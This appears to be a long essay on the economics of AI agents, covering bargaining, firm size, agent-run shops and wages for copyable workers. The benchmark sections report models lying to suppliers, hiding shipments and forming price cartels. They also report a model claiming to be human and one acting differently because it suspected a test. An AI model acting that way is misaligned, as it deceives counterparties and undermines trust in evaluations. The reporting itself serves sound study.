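If the seller is honest, the buyer gains $22.50 by being tough. If both are tough, they lose a trade worth $60. In two equilibria, one side is tough and the other is honest, but each side would rather be the tough one. In a third, each side chooses the tough agent 75% of the time. A tough agent then earns 0.25 × $52.50, or about $13, and an honest one earns the same amount, 0.25 × $30 + 0.75 × $7.50. Deals fail 56% of the time, and each side averages $13 instead of the $30 it would get if both were honest.

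In 1987 Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied similar reasoning to firms whose owners choose how to pay their managers. An owner who rewards sales as well as profit gets a manager who produces more, and a rival who knows this will produce less. Take two firms with the same costs, in a market where the price starts $30 above cost and falls by $1 with each unit sold. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns $100. If only one owner rewards sales, and does so in the most profitable way, her firm earns $112.50 and the other $56.25. If both do so, each earns $72. Customers benefit because the firms produce more and the price falls, whereas nobody benefits when the bicycle goes unsold.

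Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents could make failed deals more common, since a principal can choose how stubborn her agent is. But toughness works only if the other side believes it. A buyer who can raise her agent's limit with one message hasn't committed to that limit, and a seller who knows this can wait for her to raise it. She would need to lock the limit in a way the seller can verify. Results from Project Deal also suggest that asking an agent to be tough isn't enough to make it effective.

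It would help to know whether tough agents only move money from one side to the other or also cause deals to fail. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) proposes a way to test this for agents that negotiate with suppliers, by comparing their offers and delays with those that game theory predicts for perfectly rational bargainers.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats the choice of agent as a game whose equilibria can harm everyone, and proposes mediators to change the incentives. A mediator might, for example, collect both sides' price limits in secret and set the price. But people could lie to the mediator too. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side knows the other's valuation, and neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme without outside money can guarantee that every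 worthwhile trade happens. The theorem concerns what each side knows and wants, so it applies equally to software.

### When everyone has an agent

Shahidi and colleagues are fairly optimistic about markets where agents are common. Many firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't fit how much they call. An agent that reads every contract would make this harder. It would also compare far more sellers than a person has time for, so sellers of good products should find buyers more easily. And it could haggle over a holiday rental with many owners at once for months.

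That last change affects bargaining theory. In the best-known model, by Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns making offers, and each values a deal reached one round later at δ times the same deal now. If both are equally patient, whoever makes the first offer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ), or about 53% when δ is 0.9. This result depends on both sides preferring an earlier deal. If δ is 1, any split can be an equilibrium, so the model no longer predicts a price. Agents don't get bored, but most principals still have deadlines, such as booking a holiday before summer, so δ would usually stay a little below 1.

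Shahidi and colleagues also predict that rational agents will resist advertising that contains no useful information. The mock shop results only partly support this. Agents were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored", but advertisers also buy better positions, and for all three models a place in the top row helped a product more than the label hurt it. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, it also helped more than the shop's own badge.

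Agents can also make a market worse by making it too easy to take part. If 1,000 people apply for 1,000 similar jobs and each sends 5 applications, an employer reads 5 on average. With agents, each person might send 100. Any one applicant improves her chances by sending more, but when everyone does, employers have 20 times as much to read and there are no more jobs than before. Economists call this congestion. Shahidi and colleagues suggest small charges to discourage it, and cite the internet company Cloudflare, which lets websites charge AI agents for visiting their pages.

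Sellers may respond to better shoppers by making prices harder to compare, for instance by adding fees or selling slightly different versions of a product. Economists call this price obfuscation. Many economists expected the internet to make prices for the same product converge, but they largely did not. Agents might also reveal too much. A seller that learns the most a customer would pay can charge her that amount, so a loyal agent would sometimes have to withhold information.

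Prices can already differ from one shopper to the next. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon and two co-authors, 2026) describes a test in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one Washington supermarket, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said the differences were random and not based on personal data, and soon ended them. An agent working for one customer sees only that customer's price, but agents that shared prices with each other could detect such differences.

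Other problems become easier to solve. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because the question could count against her. If every applicant's agent asked every permitted question by default, the employer would learn nothing about her from the question. Agents could also rank thousands of jobs for each applicant, making matching systems that need long rankings practical. Both ideas are proposals, and the rankings are only as good as the agent's knowledge of the applicant. If agents agree with people on 61% of pairwise comparisons, even a perfect matching system would place many people badly.

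### Mistakes that help the buyer

*Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) presents a model in which distorted choices lower prices and leave consumers better off. The distortion comes from advertising that persuades people to pay more than a good is worth to them, but an agent that overvalues a good has the same effect on demand.

This example uses round numbers based on theirs. A monopolist with no costs faces 100 people whose valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100. It charges $50, sells to 50 people and earns $2,500. Suppose the agents of everyone who values the good at between $7 and $27 wrongly treat it as worth $27. At $27 the monopolist can sell to 93 people and earn $2,511, so it cuts the price. The 20 people whose agents made the mistake lose about $200 between them, while the other 73 buyers gain about $2,660. Together, consumers gain about $2,460, nearly twice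 the $1,250 they gained at the $50 price.

The mistakes have to follow exactly the right pattern, and there is no reason to expect that by accident. A monopolist that could choose the mistakes would make people with lower valuations willing to pay a high price, which raises the price to about $82 in Dai and Koh's example. Distorting choices can therefore push the price to $27 or about $82, depending on who controls the mistakes.

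### Open networks and closed platforms

Control depends largely on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which a customer takes from shop to shop, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and may work better there because it can use the platform's data. But it may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most, and it can't easily compare prices elsewhere.

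The same choice arises for whole networks of agents. On an open network, any customer's agent could deal with any seller's agent, much as any browser can open any website. Customers could switch easily, so companies in the middle would find it harder to charge high fees. But somebody would have to set common standards, help agents find one another and keep out fraud. A closed platform can do these things itself, and could also insure customers against an agent's mistakes. It can also charge sellers for access and decide which ones an agent sees, which gives companies with many users a reason to prefer closed platforms. In 2025, for example, Meta gave businesses free agents that only people on its own platforms could use.

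Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon argued that the agent entered its shop without permission while posing as an ordinary browser, and a federal judge blocked it. According to Manchon and co-authors, an appeals court lifted the block in August 2026, reasoning that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers. The case continues. Shahidi and colleagues warn against both giving outside agents free access and blocking them, because free access may lead shops to invest less in good product information, while blocking weakens competition. One of the five, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, though they state that the views are their own.

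Letting outside agents into shops also helps people find out how well agents serve their principals. Allouah and colleagues propose public profiles showing how strongly each shopping agent reacts to price, position and badges. Independent testers could produce these by giving different agents the same shopping task in a real shop, but they can't make that comparison if the shop admits only its own agent.

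## Would firms still exist, and how large would they be?

A shop that lends customers its own agent does in-house what an outside company could do. Every company makes choices like this. A carmaker can make its seats or buy them, and a restaurant can employ a cleaner or hire a cleaning service. Economists explain the size of firms by these choices, and most of their explanations start from a human weakness.

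### Why firms exist

Ronald Coase gave the standard explanation in 1937 for why firms exist even if markets allocate goods well. Using a market has transaction costs, because somebody has to find a partner, discover the price, and negotiate and enforce a contract for each exchange. An employer avoids many of these costs with one open-ended contract, under which the employee follows orders, within limits, in return for a wage. The firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as it would on the market. Coase thought the internal cost eventually rises because managers with more to oversee make more mistakes.

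The human limit here is attention, and slow communication makes it worse. People also know more than they can tell, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it. Economists call the knowledge they can't tell tacit knowledge. For example, a baker who judges dough by feel can't send that knowledge to head office in a report.

Oliver Williamson added opportunism, the readiness to deceive or exploit a partner when doing so is profitable. Suppose a supplier spends $1 million on a mould that fits only one carmaker's bumpers. Once she has paid for it, the carmaker can demand a lower price, because nobody else wants those bumpers. If she expects this, she won't buy the mould. A contract that covered every contingency would protect her, but people lack the foresight to write one. Making the bumpers itself solves the carmaker's problem, because there is then no separate supplier who has to fear being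 exploited.

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz based their theory of the firm on the problem of shirking. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck, it is easy to see how much they loaded together but hard to tell how much each man contributed. Each is tempted to slack, so both may gain from having someone monitor them. The monitor has a reason to watch carefully if she keeps whatever is left after paying their wages.

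Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 why such teams need an outsider. Suppose each of two workers can make an extra effort that costs her $7 and adds $10 to the team's output. If they split the output equally, each gets only $5 for her own effort and doesn't bother. An owner who does none of the work can promise each $8 if output rises by the full $20, and nothing otherwise. Each then has a reason to work if she expects the other to, and the owner keeps $4.

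Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart focus on who owns the assets. When a contract leaves a gap, the owner of an asset decides how to use it. A supplier who owns her factory can refuse demands that her contract doesn't mention, which gives her more reason to invest in the business. If a carmaker she supplies buys the factory, the carmaker gains that control and has more reason to invest, while she has less. Her investment includes her own skill and effort, which the carmaker can't buy with the factory.

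Hadfield and Koh argue that several of these limits don't apply to AI agents. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can try to give them goals that leave no reason to shirk. Whether designers can also remove opportunism is less clear.

### When both costs fall

Agents that search and haggle quickly reduce the cost of using markets, but they also reduce the cost of running firms, so firms won't necessarily shrink. Suppose a company needs a part that costs the same to produce whoever makes it. The table shows only the costs of coordinating the work.

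| | Inside the firm | On the market | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 12 | 15 | Make it |
| Both costs fall by 70% | 3.6 | 4.5 | Make it |
| Inside cost falls by 70%, market cost by 80% | 3.6 | 3.0 | Buy it |

If the inside cost falls by 70%, the company switches to buying only if the market cost falls by more than 76%. Coase had already said in a footnote that the telephone could make firms larger or smaller, depending on which of the two costs it reduced more.

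Production costs complicate this, because they matter more as coordination becomes cheaper. Suppose a specialist can make the part for 2 less than the company can. Before agents, that saving was smaller than the extra 3 it cost to use the market. After both coordination costs fall by 70%, using the market costs only 0.9 more, so the company buys from the specialist. Thomas Malone, JoAnne Yates and Robert Benjamin used similar reasoning in 1987 to predict that computers would move business from firms to markets.

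The record since then is mixed. In 1994 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American industries that had invested more in information technology later had smaller firms. But in the following decades, the largest American firms took a growing share of sales in most industries.

### Giant firms or no firms?

Hadfield and Koh begin their case for giant firms with Frank Knight's observation in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to keep growing. If human limits are mostly what has stopped firms from doing so, firms run by agents may keep growing. A firm can also use the data its agents produce as they work to improve them, and can give each improvement to all its agents at once. A firm that produces more would then have lower costs and could undercut smaller rivals. If agents trained in one industry turn out to be good at another, the firm can expand there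 too.

The change in firm size could be abrupt. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. In the model, a few conglomerates suddenly replace many specialised firms as the cost of organising falls.

A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose any two capabilities are worth an extra $1 million a year if the same firm has both. If coordinating each pair costs $1.1 million a year, no merger pays. If the cost falls to $0.9 million, every merger pays, and bigger ones pay far more. A firm with 10 capabilities has 45 pairs and gains $4.5 million a year, while one with 100 has 4,950 pairs and gains $495 million. The jump is this extreme only because every pair is equally valuable. If some were worth much more than others, firms would grow more gradually as the cost fell.

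Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig made a different argument for large firms in 2025. If AI can record and centrally process a local manager's knowledge, the scattered kind Hayek had in mind, headquarters can make the decisions she used to make. The firm can also own that knowledge, which used to leave with her when she quit. In Grossman and Hart's terms, there is then less reason for her to own the business.

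But if a firm can store knowledge, it can also sell it. If the baker's feel for dough becomes a file, a bakery chain can use it in every branch, but an independent baker could also license it. Codifying knowledge therefore reduces both costs in the table, so it doesn't by itself favour large firms.

The opposite prediction is that markets will replace firms. If agents can write contracts that cover thousands of situations and check that suppliers keep to them, the supplier with the mould no longer needs to fear the carmaker. A company might shrink to an owner who buys everything else, including management.

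Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a published comment on Hadfield and Koh's chapter, finds several obstacles to this possibility. If agents agree on a 20,000-page contract that a person has to sign, it is unclear whether she should be liable for something she can't read. The other side also needs to know that the agent represents her. Even a contract that long will have gaps, which people usually handle through trust built over years of dealing with each other.

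Employees may also withhold information that agents need. For example, an agent choosing a new component has to ask the factory's workers how much it would help them, and they may hide the benefit to avoid having to work faster. This is also a problem for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction, since headquarters can't process knowledge that people keep to themselves.

Bryan mainly argues that any reorganisation will be slow. A worker can try a chatbot without asking anyone, but agents that negotiate purchases or monitor performance require changes to what he calls architecture. By this he means the parts of a company and its surroundings that are hard to change, such as managers' skills, reputations, licensing rules and understandings with suppliers.

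He compares agents to the engine and electricity as a farmer might have seen them in 1885. The farmer could easily imagine driving to market and lighting the kitchen, but the larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, which many farmers were still waiting for thirty years later. The tractor needed new ploughs, adjustable wheels, bigger farms, grain silos and mechanics, and no single farmer could supply all of these.

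This argument applies best to companies that already exist. A company built around an agent has no old procedures to change, but it still needs customers and suppliers who will deal with it. A few such companies exist, mostly as experiments.

### Shops run by agents

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be human.

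Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter instructions. The business added a second vending machine in San Francisco and opened in New York and London, and weekly losses largely disappeared. People still stocked the shelves, made deliveries and stepped in when the agents got into trouble.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and approved financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which used up much of the money saved on discounts. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night.

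Alchian and Demsetz's supervisor is useful because she loses money if the work goes badly. Cash had no money at stake. It also ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions months in advance, neither agent noticed that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

Other parts of ordinary business organisation worked better. A separate agent for custom T-shirts and hats often made a profit, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of roles. One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic says it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, and if that is right, firms with no human staff may still need checklists.

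This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the model, tools and instructions all changed and customers gradually tired of asking for discounts. Less familiar customers were harder to handle. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, two agents at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

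Andon Labs has since opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna, an agent running on Claude, received $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It manages two human employees, though Andon Labs is their legal employer.

Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for a busy weekend. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of a Bloomberg story summarised by the Ukrainian site bzh.life. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, and rent takes about half of that. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to an SFGate report, describes a shop with no customers that was still losing money fast in September.

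In other trials, agents choose the business themselves. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real ventures started by agents, including one for same-day funeral programmes. By early December 2026, the ventures had made 12 sales in total and all 15 were losing money, with losses from $18 to $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so it is too early to tell much about how these will do.

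### How agents treat suppliers and rivals

Agents have done much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Suppliers may overcharge it, deliver late or go bankrupt. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

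Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September. The Arena column covers the four games in which the three newest models competed.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
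| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Rejected collusion about 30 times; lied to suppliers |

Running the model for a simulated year costs $810 in real fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earns 93% as much as Astra.

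Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

Models also took advantage of their rivals in some Arena games. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them all $1.50, then dropped its own price to $2.14 once they agreed.

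Actors that don't tire or dislike work can still be opportunistic in Williamson's sense. Designing agents not to shirk evidently doesn't make them honest. If a buyer has to check every claim a seller's agent makes, using the market stays expensive, and companies have more reason to make things themselves.

The models are told that only the final bank balance counts, which probably encourages this behaviour. An owner could forbid lying, but might not want to if lying is profitable, and the evidence on that is mixed. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, while Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less than earlier Claude models.

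Models may also act differently because they recognise the test. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It remembered details of the research paper behind the test and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. A low score like this may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would run a real shop, as may good behaviour by a model that suspects it is being watched.

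### A market inside one system

All these businesses have an agent in charge. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to use prices to organise agents with no one in charge. Their agents all run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions. Each has a rule for when to act, a fixed bid and an account of virtual money.

At each step of a task, the agents whose rules fit the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward its action earns. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 5 and a checker bids 7, and the finished answer earns 10.

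| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the system | 5 from the executor | 3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 7 from the checker | 2 |
| Checker | 7 to the executor | 10 as the reward | 3 |

The planner never produces an answer, but it profits by leaving the problem in a state that the executor will pay to work on. If its plan is useless and no other agent steps in, it loses 2. Every agent pays rent between tasks. The system replaces bankrupt agents with altered versions and also creates variations of rich ones. A newcomer's bid is set just above its competitors' bids, so it gets at least one chance to act.

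On a set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in the best run, but their average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent without those limits. The results in science were more convincing, with an average of 8.5% against 1.8% for a rival method, though both scores are low. Changing the rent or the rewards reduced the average in mathematics by two to five percentage points, which suggests that the economic rules helped somewhat.

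Whether this system is a firm or a market depends on the definition. It is a market by Coase's distinction between prices and orders, because prices decide which agent acts. It is a single firm by Grossman and Hart's definition, because one owner controls everything in it. The agents' money buys nothing outside the system, and the owner can change the rent or delete any agent at will. Using prices internally doesn't stop it from being a firm, since large companies have long charged their own divisions internal prices.

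The market also stops once training ends. Qi and colleagues then freeze the population and turn off all payments, so the bids only rank the agents by priority. In effect, they use a market to design an organisation that then runs without one. John (2026) notes in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that people still write the rules and that the groups have had only 10 to 17 agents.

Internal markets also have transaction costs. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), a market of cheap agents achieved 82% of a stronger model's improvement in accuracy at about a tenth of that model's cost. The agents' work cost 0.054 cents per task, but the market's assessor raised the total to 0.102 cents, so almost half the money went on running the market. *MarketBench* (2026) adds that agents must judge their own costs and limits accurately, or their bids will send work to the wrong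 agent.

Qi and colleagues argue that a central coordinator becomes a bottleneck as the number of agents grows, which is close to Coase's explanation of why firms stop growing. But software may be able to coordinate far more agents than a person can before reaching that limit. In an experiment that Anthropic described in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a working operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Few human managers could directly supervise even fifty people. An internal market might still have done the same job more cheaply.

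## What changes when a worker can be copied?

A company that needs a thousand more people has to find and hire them, mostly away from other employers, but it can start a thousand more AI agents within minutes if it has the computers. Economists have not agreed on where this kind of worker fits in their theories.

### Labour and capital

Economists divide most of what goes into production into labour and capital. Labour is the work that people do. An employer can rent a person's time but can't buy the person, and a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate, so high wages don't quickly increase the number of workers. Capital is machines, buildings and other things that people produce, own and sell. If machines of some kind earn much more than they cost to make, firms make more of them until they no longer do. High wages can therefore last for generations, while unusually high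 earnings from a machine rarely last long.

An AI agent resembles labour in that it makes decisions and can move between tasks. But a firm can own it and produce more of it, as with capital.

The closest precedent is slavery. In the comments on his essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses it to show how much economic accounts depend on legal status. If enslaved workers eat $200 worth of food while growing $1,000 worth of cotton, statisticians would presumably treat the food as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor, and record an output of $1,000. If the same people were freed and bought the same food with their wages, recorded output would rise to $1,200, although the farms produced the same amount. Electricity for a self-directed actor could likewise count either as a cost of production or as the actor's own consumption.

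Slavery is a precedent for owning workers but not for copying them. A slaveholder couldn't duplicate a skilled blacksmith, so skilled work stayed scarce.

An economist who replied to Byrnes proposes instead dividing inputs into hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information. Human brains and AI models would both count as software. This division fits AI agents better than the old one, but it doesn't show who receives the income, which was much of the reason economists wanted the old division.

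### The cost of one more copy

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) works out what copying workers would do to wages. He imagines that engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it, called an upload, on a computer. Nobody can make an upload, and today's AI agents aren't models of particular people, but most of his argument needs only a worker that somebody can copy.

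Robin Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" gives the example of an upload, a software copy of a human mind, who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with no possessions but with all her legal training. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own hardware, as long as its wages would cover the repayments. If lawyers earn $100 an hour and she would be content with $5, she keeps agreeing to copies until the wage is close to $5. Only a few uploads like her are needed, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, even though the world has more lawyers than before, and a large fraction of those lawyers are copies of her.

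An AI agent needn't have a minimum wage in this sense, so the lower limit on its wage is what it costs to run. Let c be the cost of running one more copy for an hour, m the number of tasks it completes in that hour, and h the number a person completes. If the price of a task is above c/m, anyone can profit by starting another copy. Each new copy adds to the supply and lowers the price, until the price reaches c/m. A person doing the same tasks then earns h × c/m an hour, which equals c if she works as fast as the copy.

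This result holds only if buyers care about the work and not who did it, there is a steady supply of computers at roughly constant cost, and no law or agreement limits the number of copies. Several competing sellers must also offer agents that are good enough. A company with the only capable model, or a few companies that colluded, could charge slightly less than a human wage and keep the difference between that price and the cost of running the model.

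The cost of training matters little if it is spread over many copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a type of job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get a second competitor to enter. Training that costs $10 million adds $10,000 per copy if there are a thousand copies, but only $10 if there are a million.

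Checking a worker's output can matter more when the worker can be copied. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a firm gives a task to AI only if computing and human review together cost no more than having a person do the task. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, while AI needs $8 of computing and 12 minutes of review by someone paid the same wage. The two methods then cost the same at a wage of $10 an hour, so the need for review raises the wage ceiling from $8 to $10.

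In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI caps the wage for work it can replace, but the displaced workers move to building AI, where their pay depends on what they add there. Workers can avoid the cap in this way only if there is other work for them to move to.

### An economy of emulated minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends the lawyer's story to a whole society of uploads, which he now calls ems, short for emulations. He estimates that once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust the results, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. In his scenario, most ems are copies of the most productive people scanned, and they work nearly all the time. They are poor but needn't feel hunger or pain, and many last only for one short task.

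The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), objected that employers would mostly copy the most docile workaholics, which would make ems much less like ordinary people than Hanson supposes. This objection undermines Hanson's predictions about em culture but, if anything, strengthens his prediction about wages, because docile workers accept lower pay. AI developers can go further and train an agent that never asks for pay.

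Hanson also argues that low wages would make ems less likely to be enslaved. *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Paul Krugman's explanation of Russian serfdom, which is that enslaving someone is profitable only if a free worker's wage is well above the cost of keeping him alive. Serfdom had died out in crowded medieval Europe, where wages were low anyway, but it took hold in Russia in the 16th century, when newly conquered land made labour scarce. If an em costs $10 a year to run and earns $100, Hanson argues, criminals will be tempted to copy ems in secret and force them to work, so it would be safer to let wages fall.

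That would reduce the profit from enslaving ems, but it would also leave free ems with very little. For a delegate, the $90 gap is its owner's profit, and competition between owners removes it.

### Why wages might rise first

Since the industrial revolution, machines have mostly gone along with higher wages. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, shows how the same model can produce both this history and a later collapse. Output is

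Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour is L = H + U, the number of people plus the number of machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first such machines cost more than they would earn, so U is zero. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person.

Once intelligent machines are cheap enough to be worth buying, each must earn a yearly amount equal to its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly rate at which the price is falling. The falling price matters because an investor who waits can buy the machine for less. People doing the same work earn the same amount. If a machine costs $100,000, interest is 5% and prices halve every two years, the machine and the worker each earn about $40,000 a year at first and about $1,200 a year ten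 years later.

The economy grows much faster when workers can be copied, because the workforce can expand as quickly as factories can make computers. With numbers Hanson considers cautious, annual growth rises from 4.3% to 45%. A population whose wages are falling could still become richer if it kept a constant share of the capital.

In a more realistic version, machines take over one type of job at a time. Doing one job better makes the others more valuable, as when better surveying makes builders more useful. Wages can keep rising while many jobs are still done only by people, and start falling only when few such jobs are left. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) supports the prediction that wages rise at first, estimating that further automation would currently raise average wages but lower workers' share of national income.

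Hanson notes that his result holds whether people own the machines or the machines are free and repay loans for their own construction. Lenders and owners need the same return, so a machine has to earn the same amount either way. Freeing the machines would change who gets any money left over, but not what a human competitor can charge.

### Comparative advantage at eight cents an hour

Even if workers can be copied, people will still have a comparative advantage in something, but that isn't enough to predict how much they will earn.

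Suppose a copy of an agent can make 100 reports or 50 designs in an hour, and a person can make 2 reports or 4 designs. The copy gives up two reports for every design it makes, while the person gives up half a report. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in designs, although the copy makes them more than twelve times as fast.

| | Copies are scarce | Anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour |
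|---|---|---|
| Price of a report | $1 | 1 cent |
| Price of a design | $2 | 2 cents |
| Person's hourly earnings from reports | $2 | 2 cents |
| Person's hourly earnings from designs | $8 | 8 cents |

When copies are scarce, a copy earns $100 an hour from either product, so its owner won't undercut the person by selling designs for less than $2 each. When anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour, competition lowers the price of a design to 2 cents. The person still earns four times as much from designs as from reports, as the theory predicts, but she earns a hundredth of what she did before.

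She still gains from trade. An hour of designing pays for eight reports, and she could have written only two herself in that time. If she needed only reports and designs, she would be at least as well off as in a world without copies. But she also needs food and housing, which copies may not make cheaper. If data centres bid for the same land and energy, food and housing could become more expensive.

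Comparative advantage can also fail to predict who does which task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) considers jobs with several steps, where a person has to check the AI's work before taking over. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and a person can do the second step by hand in 4. On its own, the second step is faster by hand. But if the AI has already done the first step, the person would need 9 minutes to check that work and do the second step, whereas letting the AI do both requires only one 5-minute check at the end. The second step therefore goes to the AI, even though the person is better at it.

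### What if computing power stays scarce?

The economics blogger Noah Smith gives the best-known defence of comparative advantage in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024; republished 2026). In his example, a given amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same time. Even though the AI is the better doctor, it makes sense to use it as an engineer and see the human doctor, because using it as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. Smith adds that more computing power wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for it.

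The example works only if nobody can build more computing power cheaply. If the computing power for one AI appointment cost $50 to supply, firms would keep adding more until its least valuable use was worth about $50, and an AI appointment would cost about that much. If five human appointments are worth one of the AI's, as Smith's figures imply, the human doctor could charge at most $10. Richer customers may want far more computing, but that would keep the price high only if suppliers couldn't meet the demand.

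Smith thinks they may not be able to, because chip factories keep getting more expensive. Despite his title, he says only that limits on computing power make good human jobs possible, not certain, and he favours some legal limit on data centres' use of land and energy. As a warning, he cites horses, which kept their comparative advantage in pulling things but lost their place in cities when cars made better use of the space.

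In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the total supply of computing power will grow without limit. Under these assumptions, a person in the long run earns at most what it would cost to replace her with computers, which depends on what that scarce computing power could produce elsewhere. If the computing power needed to do an hour of a plumber's work would produce $30 of value elsewhere, the plumber can earn up to $30 for that hour. Her pay then stays there even if the economy grows tenfold.

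When workers can be copied, human labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If all human work is worth as much as one unit of computing power and the economy has 99 units, wages make up about 1% of total income.

Building enough computers to imitate human workers in large numbers could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, enough to imitate only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But an AI system doesn't have to imitate a brain, and can already do some tasks with far less computing than these figures suggest.

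### Bottlenecks and the human touch

People could also stay well paid if the economy can't grow without some task that only they can do. Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if growth cannot continue unless more of it gets done or its price rises without limit. Energy production is a likely example. As copies multiply in other tasks, people who do a bottleneck task become more valuable. But once AI can do the task too, their pay drops to the cost of the computing needed to do it. The drop is gradual if computing power is the main limit, but it can be sudden if computing power is plentiful and each advance depends on a new algorithm.

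Restrepo calls other work supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include hospitality, crafts and the work of judges. People may keep these jobs, but he doesn't expect their pay to keep rising, because high enough pay would make the jobs worth automating.

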